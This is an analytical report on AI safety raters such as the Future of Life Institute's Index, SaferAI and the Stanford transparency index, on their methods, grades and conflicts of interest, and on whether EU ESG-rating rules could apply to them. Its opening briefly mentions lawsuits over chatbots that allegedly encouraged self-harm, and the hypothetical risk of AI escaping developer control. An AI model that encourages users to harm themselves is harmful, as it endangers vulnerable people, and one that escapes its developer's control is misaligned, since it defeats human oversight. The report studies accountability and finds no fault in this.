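# Accountability duties for organizations that grade AI developers on safety

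## Who grades AI developers on safety and what binds the graders today

An AI safety rating is a grade or score that an outside organization gives a company for how it manages the risks of the AI systems it builds. Some of those risks have already led to lawsuits, including over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. Others have not materialized, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. AI companies publish long technical documents about their precautions, but a letter grade is much easier to use.

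A rater is an organization that publishes a grade, and a rated firm is a company that receives one, whether or not it asked to be graded. Raters try to hold companies to account, but few outside rules govern how raters work. If a rater gets a fact wrong, has a stake in the result, or changes its method between editions, for now it largely decides for itself what it owes its readers and the rated firm.

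### Four raters

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition of its ratings since November 2024. It gives nine companies letter grades for their overall conduct, including pre-release testing, whistleblower policies and positions on legislation. At the start of December 2026, the institute's home page still showed this Summer 2026 edition and no later one.

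SaferAI, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes as a France-based nonprofit, grades something much narrower, companies' safety frameworks. These are the documents in which a developer sets out how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 51%. SaferAI last updated its public ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

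Academics at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, named for the large general-purpose AI models of the kind behind today's chatbots. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a single question or practice on which a rater assesses a firm. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Many of the indicators concern safety, such as whether a company discloses its risk evaluations, but companies earn points for disclosure, so a company could describe a reckless practice in full and score well for it.

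AI Lab Watch is a one-person project by Zach Stein-Perlman, who last updated it in September 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced a rebuilt version, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

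These raters rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute has also placed Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues reasonably explain the difference by saying that they graded only the text of the frameworks, and that Meta's text makes firmer commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases that let the company decide later. They say the ratings complement each other by measuring different things, but this helps only readers who know what each rater measured, which the percentages alone don't show.

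The ratings are also not fully independent of one another. For its Summer 2026 grades, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for judging frameworks and evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own reviewers did the scoring. It also used AI Lab Watch's record of the safety research that companies publish. A factual mistake by SaferAI could therefore reappear in the Index, and agreement between the two about a company's framework may be one piece of evidence rather than two.

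### How the Summer 2026 Index reached its grades

The institute's staff first chose 37 indicators, keeping 35 from the previous edition and adding one on how companies respond to major safety incidents and one on military use of their AI. The indicators fall into six domains, each graded separately: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). Existential Safety covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

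The staff then selected the companies. They started from a public leaderboard of model capabilities as of 11 April 2026, considered who was still investing in frontier systems, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, from France, entered for the first time. DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten at the cut-off, but the staff kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment in advanced research.

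The staff relied mainly on public evidence: model documentation, research papers, policy documents, interviews, benchmark results and press reports. On 20 April they also emailed each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered every previous survey. Completing the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so failing to answer counts against a company directly and also leaves gaps in the evidence about it.

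On 3 June the staff stopped collecting evidence and sent the evidence to seven outside reviewers. Six, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, hold university posts in AI or its governance. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave letter grades against absolute standards, so in principle every company could have earned an A or an F. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get the overall grade. It does not disclose individual reviewers' grades.

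The letters follow the American grade-point scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and so on down to 0 for an F.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
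| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded |

An outsider can approximate Anthropic's overall score from the table but cannot reproduce it. The company's six domain grades were a B+, a B, two B-s, a C+ and, for Existential Safety, a D+. These convert to 3.3, 3.0, 2.7, 2.7, 2.3 and 1.3, which average 2.55. The published score is 2.66, presumably because the institute averaged the reviewers' numbers before rounding each domain to a letter.

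The same edition is also slightly inconsistent about OpenAI's grade. The results table gives the company a C, down from a C+, but the opening paragraph of the results chapter gives it a C+ with the same score of 2.28. This conflict leaves it unclear whether OpenAI's grade fell between December and July.

### Ratings, audits, certifications and benchmarks

The Index's reviewers relied on published material and whatever five companies chose to add, but readers can easily mistake a grade like this for the result of an audit. An auditor has access to a company's internal records, systems and staff, and checks them against a fixed standard. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

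Stelling and colleagues write that a company with strong internal practices but thin documentation will score too low, while one with good commitments but poor follow-through will score too high. As an example of the second kind, they cite xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. They write that outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of company apart without independent auditing. They also credit a company for committing to a process regardless of its quality, so a firm could earn points for hiring outside auditors who lack the expertise to find problems.

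Audits of this kind may be coming. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. These audits could give raters much better evidence if the companies or the government publish the findings.

A certification is a formal statement that a product or organization meets a standard, which the holder can usually show to customers. None of the four raters issues one. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned its business readers that the scores "are not certifications" of how safely any model performs in use. It suggested treating the Index as a guide to how well a supplier governs itself rather than as a ranking of products.

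A model benchmark tests the AI system rather than the company. Researchers give many models the same tasks and record what they do. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a recent tracker that found large differences in how leading models behave when they act as autonomous agents. The models that did worst were open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Four of the Index's 37 indicators are benchmark results, so a benchmark can contribute to a rating, but a company can do relatively well on one and poorly on the other. Alibaba Cloud's models did better on the benchmarks than the reviewers expected, and the company got a C- for Current Harms, but it got an F for Risk Assessment, which covers how a company tests its systems for dangerous abilities.

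### Who pays, and who relies on the grades

All four ratings are unsolicited, meaning no company commissions them, and anyone can read them for free. This avoids the familiar danger that a rater will grade generously because its income depends on the companies it grades. But it also means that neither companies that think the work is shoddy nor readers who stop trusting the grades can discipline the raters by withholding payment.

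Companies can still refuse to cooperate, and many do. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies that the Stanford team approached in 2024 agreed to submit a transparency report, but only 30% did in 2025. Refusing gives companies little leverage, though. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepare their own reports and engage with the team score considerably higher, so refusing mostly lowers a company's own score. It also leaves the rater with worse evidence, which doesn't help readers.

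The grades nevertheless reach a large audience. The web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, *Nature* and Reuters among the outlets that covered the December 2025 edition. In July 2026 the news agency AFP distributed a story on the new grades, which Digital Journal published as *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). Local American radio stations also carried the findings. WKNO's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) called the Index a "third-party review", a phrase that could equally describe an audit.

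Qualifications tend to get lost when others report the grades. The institute wrote that even the strongest performers "remain far from meeting adequate safety expectations". *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), a newsletter about the same grades, opened by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts", although those experts had given it a C+. A company can rank first among nine without being safe, but a ranking encourages readers to assume that the winner is safe, which gives it an endorsement that no reviewer intended.

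The margins at the bottom of the table can be tiny. In December 2025 The Independent reported that Alibaba Cloud had come last, just behind DeepSeek. Alibaba Cloud scored 0.98 and DeepSeek 1.02 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The index weights six domains equally, so moving a company one step in one domain (from a D to a D+, say) changes its overall score by at least 0.05. One such error would have been enough to put DeepSeek last instead.

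Rated firms pay attention as well, although much of the evidence comes from the raters. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He had earlier told Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, that Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy was an improvement. The Stanford team has firmer evidence because the companies' responses are documented. Wan and colleagues report that, for the 2024 edition, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal procedures for preparing their submissions. Wan and colleagues also say the first edition contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress.

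So a grade that is too low could hurt a company's standing with customers, recruits or legislators, and one that is too high could improve it undeservedly. The size of these effects is hard to judge. The press coverage is good evidence that many people see the grades, but much weaker evidence that anyone has signed or cancelled a contract because of one.

### Four duties a rater could owe

1. Publish the methodology. A rater would set out its indicators, its evidence and its aggregation rule (the rule that turns many separate judgements into one overall grade) in enough detail for an outsider to check the result. Readers have no access to the companies, so they cannot test a grade against the facts inside the firm. The method is the part they can test.

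2. Disclose conflicts of interest, meaning any funding, job, advisory work or campaign that gives the rater or its reviewers a stake in the outcome. SaferAI contributed to the writing of the safety framework of G42, a developer whose framework it then ranked third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, and a reader can discount the score accordingly. Had they left the footnote out, nothing in the number itself would have given the connection away.

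3. Let the rated firm correct and reply. The company would see the facts about itself before publication and could point out errors, without any say over the method or the grade, and the rater would print its disagreement beside the result. Often the company alone holds the document that would expose a mistake. It may also object to the yardstick. Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the Index penalizes open-source developers, whose customers can build in safety controls of their own. That objection deserves an answer whether or not it is right, and someone who reads only the scorecard will not come across it.

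4. Revise in versions. Each edition and each later change would carry a date and an explanation, so that readers can tell whether a company changed or the measurement did. The average score in the Stanford index fell by 17 points in 2025, in an edition for which the team had also rewritten its indicators and, as Stanford CRFM says, raised the bar for several of them. Someone who sees only the two averages will put the whole fall down to the companies.

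The duties place a burden on raters. Wan and colleagues needed a year to produce their 2025 edition, partly because they dealt so extensively with the companies, and a single volunteer could not run the same process. A company with a large legal department could also use a right to correct the facts to wear down a critic it dislikes. These problems are reasons to scale the duties to the rater's size and to keep companies from influencing their grades. But they do little to justify hiding a conflict of interest or changing a published grade without saying so, since disclosure takes even a small rater very little effort.

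### What binds raters now

Raters today are subject only to general laws. A company can sue for defamation over a false statement of fact that damages its reputation, but a grade is largely an opinion, and courts usually protect opinions more than statements of fact. Charity law governs how a nonprofit uses its money and pursues its purposes, but it has little bearing on whether a grade is right, and it doesn't cover private individuals who publish grades online.

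Academic norms are stricter. Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the 2025 Stanford index, took a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies in the index. A footnote on the paper's first page gives the date and the employer. It adds that the team had finalized all the scores beforehand, that Klyman then left the project, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. This good practice came from academic custom, which has much less influence on raters outside universities.

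The raters have also made promises of their own. The Future of Life Institute says that it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and will continue to document its sources and assumptions, and its web page gives an email address for corrections. Stelling and colleagues say that SaferAI keeps its method fixed so that scores remain comparable over time, although they also say that they narrowed its scope after the first edition in 2024, which covered system cards and research papers as well as frameworks. A rater that broke such a promise would probably risk only its reputation. In the European Union, by contrast, binding rules took effect on 2 July 2026 for raters who score companies on their environmental, social and governance records for investors.

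## What financial regulators ask of ESG raters, and whether AI raters would be covered

ESG ratings score companies on their environmental, social and governance records. A fund manager who wants to avoid companies with poor labor practices can buy ratings of many companies instead of investigating each one. Until recently, the firms that sell these ratings had about as much freedom as AI safety raters have now, and people made similar complaints about them.

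### What IOSCO found in 2021

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) sets standards for national securities regulators. It studied ESG raters because investors increasingly relied on them, while regulators mostly had no authority over them. IOSCO's *Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) Ratings and Data Products Providers* (2021) reports the findings. IOSCO held roundtables in December 2020, and in January 2021 it sent a questionnaire to more than 65 raters, users of ratings and rated companies. In July it published draft recommendations, which drew 61 responses, three from individuals and the rest from organizations including ratings firms, banks and environmental groups.

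Raters and users disagreed about what the ratings were supposed to measure. Methods were opaque, and one respondent called the whole evaluation a "black box". Some industries and regions got much more coverage than others. Some raters also sold consulting services to the companies they rated, including advice on improving their ratings.

The rated companies complained about every stage of the rating process. Raters sent them long questionnaires at unpredictable times, often without explaining why they wanted the information. Some companies believed they had received a failing grade for leaving a question blank, though nobody had told them blanks would count against them. Raters changed their methods without notice, which made it hard to tell whether a company had improved. Investors usually saw the final report before the company did, and some raters charged the company to see it.

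IOSCO attributed part of this to the fact that investors bought most of the ratings by subscription, which gave raters no particular incentive to deal carefully with the companies. Users told IOSCO that they generally did not formally verify the ratings. Some large asset managers were building their own.

The evidence is fairly thin by academic standards. IOSCO surveyed a small group and warns that the comments it quotes are not representative, so the survey shows that the problems existed but not how common they were. Still, respondents included both buyers of ratings and the organizations being rated, which have different interests, and both groups complained about opaque methods.

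### Ten voluntary recommendations

IOSCO addressed its ten final recommendations to four different groups.

| No. | Addressed to | What they could consider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regulators | Paying more attention to ESG ratings and raters |
| 2 | Raters | Written procedures for high-quality ratings, with defined and transparent methods |
| 3 | Raters | Policies that keep decisions independent of political and economic interference |
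| 4 | Raters | Identifying conflicts of interest, then avoiding, managing or disclosing them |
| 5 | Raters | Making public disclosure a priority, including of methods |
| 6 | Raters | Protecting confidential information that companies share |
| 7 | Users | Checking what a rating measures, how, and with what limitations |
| 8 | Raters | Gathering information from companies more efficiently |
| 9 | Raters | Responding to issues that rated companies raise, while staying objective |
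| 10 | Rated companies | Making their own sustainability disclosures easier to find and use |

All ten recommendations use the phrase "could consider", and none is binding. A few respondents to the draft had asked IOSCO to delete the detailed action points or make clear that they were voluntary. The final version describes the action points as examples of steps raters can choose to take. IOSCO also suggested that regulators encourage the industry to write its own codes of conduct. AI raters could write theirs without waiting for legislation.

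IOSCO recommended that regulators not make ESG ratings a basis for legal compliance, because it wanted to avoid mechanical reliance on them. The same concern would apply if a government bought software only from companies that an AI safety rater had graded C or higher. Such a rule would give an outside group's judgement the force of law and give companies a much stronger reason to dispute every grade.

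### How the EU regulation works

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) turned much of this advice into law. Its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, cite the IOSCO report and note that no member state was supervising ESG raters. The EU's legislators worried that each of the 27 member states would eventually write its own rules.

An EU-based rater now generally needs authorization from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises ESG raters directly. The rater submits information about its owners, senior managers, staff, methods and conflict-of-interest policies. ESMA has 25 working days to check that the application is complete and then normally 90 more to decide, or 120 in some cases. If ESMA misses the deadline, the application counts as rejected. Authorization is valid across the EU, and ESMA keeps a public register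 of all raters allowed to operate there.

A rater from outside the EU can operate there in three ways. It can rely on supervision at home if the European Commission has decided that its home country's rules are equivalent. An authorized EU company in the same corporate group can endorse its ratings and take responsibility for them. Or ESMA can directly recognize a small enough rater if it complies with the regulation and appoints a legal representative in the EU.

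An authorized rater has duties covering its methods, conflicts of interest, dealings with rated companies and record-keeping. European Union law lets ESMA enforce these duties by demanding documents, questioning staff and inspecting offices, without warning if necessary. If ESMA finds a violation, it can publish a notice, order the rater to end it, temporarily suspend publication of the rater's ratings, or withdraw its authorization. It can also fine the rater up to 10% of its annual net turnover. If the rater profited from the violation, the fine must at least match the profit. A rater that ignores an order to end a violation faces a daily penalty of 3% of its average daily turnover, for up to six months. Raters can challenge the fines before the EU's Court of Justice.

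### The non-interference rule

A government could abuse these powers to get a better rating for a favored company. Article 28 of the European Union regulation therefore forbids ESMA, the Commission and national authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or methodologies. Under this non-interference rule, ESMA can punish a rater for keeping its method secret or hiding a conflict of interest, but it can't order the rater to give carbon emissions more weight or to raise a company's score.

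The recitals justify the rule on the grounds that investors want different things from a rating, and raters with different methods can compete to provide them. IOSCO had made a similar case for variety, provided that raters disclose their methods and follow them consistently.

The line between supervising a rater and interfering with its method is not always clear. Article 15(7) requires methods that are "rigorous, systematic, independent and capable of justification", and ESMA can hardly check whether a method is rigorous without examining its content. The regulation also requires separate environmental, social and governance ratings, unless the rater discloses how it weighted the three in a combined rating. A rater could reasonably say that this already interferes a little with its method, although asking it to justify a choice is much less intrusive than making the choice for it.

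The rule would matter even more for AI safety ratings. The Future of Life Institute's grades partly reflect companies' positions on legislation, so an official who could change them could reward companies for supporting the government's bills. The official could also soften criticism of a company that the government relies on. Any public body that supervised AI raters would need a similar, and probably stricter, prohibition.

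### The transition in 2026

Raters already working in the EU did not need authorization on 2 July, when the regulation began to apply. ESMA's *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026) sets out the deadlines. These raters had until 2 August to tell ESMA that they wanted to continue, and until 2 November to apply. Small raters that wanted to use lighter rules had until 2 November to notify ESMA. Raters that met the deadlines may keep operating while ESMA decides, and those that missed them must stop. Since 2 November, fund managers and other third parties may publish a rater's ESG ratings only if the rater has applied or notified ESMA and appears in the register.

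ESMA's *List of registered ESG providers* (2026), dated 13 August, shows 13 raters: five in Germany, four in Italy, two in Austria and one each in France and Slovakia. All had registered as small raters, and none had full authorization. The list is little guide to how larger raters will fare, since their deadline to apply was still almost three months away. Under ESMA's normal decision periods, a small rater that gave notice on the last day might wait until March 2027 for a decision, and a larger one until at least April.

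The EU published its detailed rules on ESMA's fees and on the procedure for fines only in July, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on fees and fines for ESG rating providers* (2026). Linklaters, another law firm, notes that the supplementary rules apply retroactively from 2 July.

More changes may follow. The European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards the further development of capital market integration* summarizes a Commission proposal to revise several financial laws, and the law firm Arthur Cox lists the ESG regulation among them. The proposal becomes law only if Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both agree. The Commission must also evaluate the regulation by 2 January 2029, considering whether its scope is right and whether the non-interference rule has helped to improve the quality of ratings.

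Britain is also starting to regulate ESG raters, but more slowly. Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its final rules on 3 November. ESG raters will need FCA authorization to operate in the UK from 29 June 2028.

### Would an AI safety index be an ESG rating?

The EU regulation mentions AI only as a tool that raters might use. But its definition of an ESG rating is broad, so an AI safety rater with any connection to Europe has reason to check whether it is covered. ESMA's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) for products starts with the definition and then turns to the exclusions. ESMA warns that the tool is not legal advice. The analysis below is one reading of the text, and ESMA or a court could disagree with it.

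Article 3(1) of the European Union regulation defines an ESG rating as an opinion or score about environmental, social and human rights, or governance factors. It can concern a company's characteristics, exposure to risks, or impact. To qualify, it must be based on both an established methodology and a defined ranking system. It doesn't matter what the rater calls the result, or whether the company asked for it or supplied information.

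The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* probably fits this definition, at least in part. One of its six domains is Governance and Accountability, another covers current harms, and the regulation extends to ratings of a single factor or even part of one. The letter grades also look like a defined ranking system. ESMA's *Defined ranking system* (2026) says such a system needs two or more preset, ordered categories, including a lowest and a highest level, and a scale from F to A+ meets those requirements. Whether the Stanford transparency index qualifies is less certain, because a score out of 100 has a top and a bottom but no obvious categories.

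The institute could argue that it isn't covered. Each of its reviewers decides how much weight to give each indicator, so perhaps its methodology isn't "established" in the required sense. The regulation also doesn't define social or governance factors. A whistleblower policy is clearly a matter of governance, but a plan for controlling an AI system smarter than its developers is much harder to classify. FESE (2025), the federation of European stock exchanges, asked ESMA for a more specific definition.

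A rater could be covered even if no investor uses its grades, because the definition doesn't mention investors. According to the recitals, companies also use ESG ratings to choose suppliers. A business that checks an AI developer's safety grade before buying its software would be doing something similar.

To be covered, the rater must also be a legal person, such as a company or association, that issues ratings "on a professional basis". This excludes AI Lab Watch, which one individual runs. ESMA's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) interprets the phrase as issuing ratings "as a professional or commercial service". A nonprofit whose paid staff regularly produce an index could arguably meet this test without selling anything. The legislators seem to have thought so too, since otherwise they would hardly have needed a special exemption for nonprofits.

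### Where the rater is based, and whether it charges

Under Article 2(1) of the European Union regulation, a rater based in the EU counts as operating there as soon as it publishes a rating on its website. A rater based elsewhere counts as operating in the EU only if it distributes ratings by subscription or other contract to financial firms, certain other companies or public bodies in the EU.

The Future of Life Institute is American, and publishing a free report on the web is not distribution by contract, so its index falls outside the regulation at this step, regardless of how many Europeans read it. A US nonprofit with a permanent European office might count as established in the EU, because under Recital 28 a rater can be established there if it carries out real activity through stable arrangements. It is unclear whether a few lobbyists in Brussels would meet that test.

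SaferAI is in a different position because it is based in France. If its ratings of safety frameworks meet the definition, posting them online counts as operating in the EU, and it needs an exemption to avoid supervision.

Article 2(2)(q) probably provides an exemption, because it excludes ratings that nonprofits publish for non-commercial purposes. But a nonprofit loses the exemption if it charges companies to report data or get rated through its platform, or if it charges users for access to any information on its ratings. Because "any information" is so broad, a French nonprofit could publish all its grades for free and still fall under the regulation if it sold a spreadsheet of the underlying scores.

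| Rater | Operating in the EU? | Nonprofit exemption? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nonprofit, everything free online | No | Not needed | Not covered |
| French nonprofit, everything free online | Yes | Yes | Not covered |
| French nonprofit that sells detailed scores | Yes | No | Covered if the scores are ESG ratings |
| US nonprofit that sells subscriptions to EU banks | Yes | No | Covered if the scores are ESG ratings |

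A nonprofit can accept donations, even from someone with a stake in the grades, without losing its exemption. Paid consulting for a rated company isn't on the list of forbidden charges either, although ESMA might see it as a sign that the ratings serve a commercial purpose. The exemption therefore depends on how a rater earns money from its ratings and hardly at all on whether it is independent. If a rater wrongly claims the exemption, ESMA can fine it or temporarily stop it from publishing.

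Under recital 23, exempt nonprofits should still "endeavour to integrate the transparency requirements" where applicable. This is only a request, because recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own. The regulation's chapter on transparency covers methods, the main risks of conflicts of interest, and changes to methods. The duty to notify a company before publishing its first rating, so that the company can point out factual errors, is in a different chapter. A nonprofit could therefore follow recital 23 fully without giving companies a chance to check its facts.

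### The lighter rules for small raters

A nonprofit that loses its exemption might still avoid the full regulation, because Article 5 of the European Union text creates a temporary regime for small raters based in the EU. Under EU accounting law, a company is generally small if it stays within two of three limits: 50 employees, €10 million in turnover and €5 million in assets. Many AI safety nonprofits would be small enough to qualify.

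Small raters register with ESMA instead of seeking authorization. They must keep their ratings independent, prevent their business interests from distorting the results, and use a method they can justify. They must also make the same disclosures as large raters to the public, users, and rated companies. ESMA can investigate and fine them too. But they don't have to give companies advance notice or set up a system for handling complaints. They are also exempt from the general ban on selling consulting services and from several expensive internal requirements, such as a permanent oversight function.

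The relief ends after three years, or sooner if the rater grows too large. The rater then has six months to apply for full authorization, although it can still ask ESMA to waive a few governance requirements. So the legislators seem to have seen these rules as help for new and growing businesses rather than a permanent standard for small ones.

American raters can't use the lighter regime in Article 5. A small French nonprofit that sold subscriptions to European banks could register under it, but a US nonprofit of the same size selling the same product would probably need recognition from ESMA, which means complying with the whole regulation. This is odd if the aim is to match the burden to the rater's size, though ESMA presumably finds it harder to supervise a rater on another continent.

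Article 5 is a better starting point than the full regulation for a small nonprofit that wants to adopt good practices voluntarily. The duties it keeps mostly take little work. Publishing a method and a list of conflicts of interest, for example, takes some staff time but no compliance department. Article 5 also drops many requirements that are unrealistic for a tiny organization. Under the full rules, for instance, someone who had no part in a rating must investigate any complaint about it, and a one-person project has no such person.

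Dropping advance notice makes much less sense for AI raters than for ESG raters. An ESG rater may cover thousands of companies, so contacting each one takes a lot of work. The Future of Life Institute covers only nine and already emails them a survey. Sending each company the facts about itself would add little work, especially since the full regulation requires only two working days' notice before a first rating. The best template for a small AI rater is probably Article 5 plus a chance for companies to correct the facts.

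### How far the comparison with ESG ratings goes

AI safety ratings share the features of ESG ratings that caused most of the trouble. Both condense many judgements into one grade, depend heavily on what companies disclose, and often differ from one rater to the next. Companies also lose points for not answering the Future of Life Institute's survey, which resembles the complaint about blank ESG questionnaires, but the institute discloses this penalty and some ESG raters apparently did not.

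ESG rules exist mainly to protect investors and financial markets. A bad ESG rating can lead a pension fund to put money in the wrong company. A bad AI safety grade might mislead a voter, a legislator, a job applicant or a business customer, and that harm is much harder to measure. Nobody has shown that it is comparable, which weakens the case for heavy regulation of AI raters, but there is a stronger case for requiring them to disclose details publicly. The European Union regulation reserves some details for rated companies and for people who receive ratings under a contract. AI raters mostly have no such customers, so their readers will see only the details they publish.

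Commercial raters sell their methods, so IOSCO and the EU let them keep trade secrets. A nonprofit that gives its ratings away has much less to lose by explaining exactly how it calculated them. EU fines might have little effect on a donor-funded group, because they depend on turnover and it may have almost none. ESMA could still threaten to stop it from publishing. That is a normal sanction for a financial business, but using it against a charity that criticizes powerful companies would look a lot like censorship.

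AI raters also grade very few companies, which makes it easy to consult each one but harder to test the method. IOSCO suggested that ESG raters regularly evaluate their methods against the ratings they have produced. With only nine companies to compare, and most of the catastrophes still hypothetical, an AI rater can't learn much from checking whether the companies it graded low were more dangerous. It has to justify its choice of indicators by argument, and readers need to see its reasoning.

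The comparison with ESG raters is weakest for AI raters that openly campaign. ESG raters in the EU must keep their work independent of "all political and economic influences or constraints". Some AI safety raters exist partly to change policy, and the Future of Life Institute grades companies on their attitude to the kind of legislation it supports. Applied literally, an independence rule might disqualify it from rating anyone. That would be bad, because people who think AI is dangerous are among those most willing to do this work for free, and a campaigner can still get the facts right. A more sensible rule would let advocates issue ratings but require them to state clearly what they advocate and who funds them.

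## Publishing a methodology that outsiders can check

If the Future of Life Institute has published enough, a reader who wants to know why xAI got an F in July 2026 can look up the evidence, apply the institute's rules and either arrive at the same F or find the step they disagree with. This is a high standard, but trying to reproduce a grade is a good way to find out what a rater has left out.

### What EU law makes public

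An outsider who wants to rebuild a grade needs everything in the first column of the table below. The European Union regulation on ESG ratings covers almost all of it but divides it between two audiences. Article 23 requires a rater to publish some information in a separate section of its website. Article 24 requires it to give more detail to the companies it rates and to customers who receive its ratings by subscription or other contract. Annex III lists what each audience gets.

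| What an outsider needs | What the EU makes public | What only customers and rated companies get | Summer 2026 Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Objective, scope and time horizon | Nothing further | Published, but mixes several aims |
| Indicators | Topics covered | Performance indicators for each factor | All 37 published with definitions |
| Evidence | Overview of data sources | Detailed account of sources and quality checks | Published in full, with survey answers |
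| Grading scale | Whether grades are absolute or relative | Nothing further | Published for each domain |
| Weights | Weights of the E, S and G categories | Weighting method for indicators | Domains count equally, indicators have no fixed weights |
| Reviewers' marks | Nothing | Nothing | Confidential |
| Aggregation rule | Overview of the method | More detail, plus separate E, S and G results | Simple averages, with an unclear rounding rule |
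| Missing data | Overview of how the rater estimates it | Use of estimates and industry averages | Left to each reviewer |
| Known limits | Limits of data and methods | Shortcomings and what the rater did about them | Published |
| Use of AI | Where the rater used it, with limitations and risks | Explanation of the AI method | Not mentioned in the methodology chapter |

EU rules require a rater that combines environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores to publish how much each of the three counts, but let it reserve the weights of individual indicators for customers and rated companies. Article 15(13) also lets it withhold trade secrets. The public can therefore learn roughly how an ESG rating works, but probably can't recalculate one. The Index would already meet most of the EU's public disclosure requirements, yet outsiders still can't rebuild its grades.

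Article 18 requires authorized raters to keep records for five years in a form that makes it possible to "replicate and fully understand" how they reached each rating. The records include the analysts' names, their working papers and any departures from the usual method. ESMA can inspect these records, which helps it enforce the Article 15(7) requirement that raters apply their methods continuously and transparently. Small raters under the temporary regime are exempt from Article 18.

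AI safety raters have no supervisor who can ask for their files. Unless they publish this material or show it to an independent checker, outsiders cannot tell whether they followed their own method. They therefore have good reason to publish more than Article 23 requires.

AI safety graders could also easily adopt one EU disclosure rule. A rater that issues an unsolicited rating must say so prominently to customers and rated companies, and must state whether the company knew about the rating, whether it took part, and whether the rater had access to the company's managers and internal documents. The Index comes close, since its results table has a row for survey responses. A line beside each grade saying that the institute had no internal access would make it harder to mistake the grade for an audit.

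### How much of the Index an outsider can check

The evidence is the strongest part of the Index. The Future of Life Institute published the same appendix of grading sheets that it gave its reviewers. The sheets summarize what it found about each company on each indicator, and many entries give page numbers in the original documents. A reader who suspects that the staff misread a company's safety report can check the original.

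The letter grades are also reasonably clear. In Current Harms, for example, an A means no meaningful safety failures, a C means occasional moderate ones, and an F means widespread failures with serious harms uncontrolled. Reviewers could disagree about what counts as "occasional", but they started from the same descriptions. The institute openly acknowledges that it can't assess some things, such as how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this.

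The Index's purpose is less clear. The institute says it assesses how responsibly companies develop and deploy advanced AI, but its domains measure different things. Risk Assessment covers tests that companies have carried out, Safety Frameworks covers written commitments, and Current Harms covers results. EU raters have to say whether a rating is backward-looking or forward-looking, and the Index is both, because the Existential Safety domain covers systems that don't exist yet. An average of these domains is hard to interpret, because a company could make up for poor results with good written commitments.

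The description of one domain, Governance and Accountability, is also confusing. According to the methodology chapter, the domain covers how openly companies share information and what they say about legislation, but its four indicators are about company structure and whistleblowing. The indicator on legislation is in Information Sharing. This looks like an editing mistake. It probably didn't mislead the reviewers, who had the indicators, but it could mislead a reader who looks only at the description.

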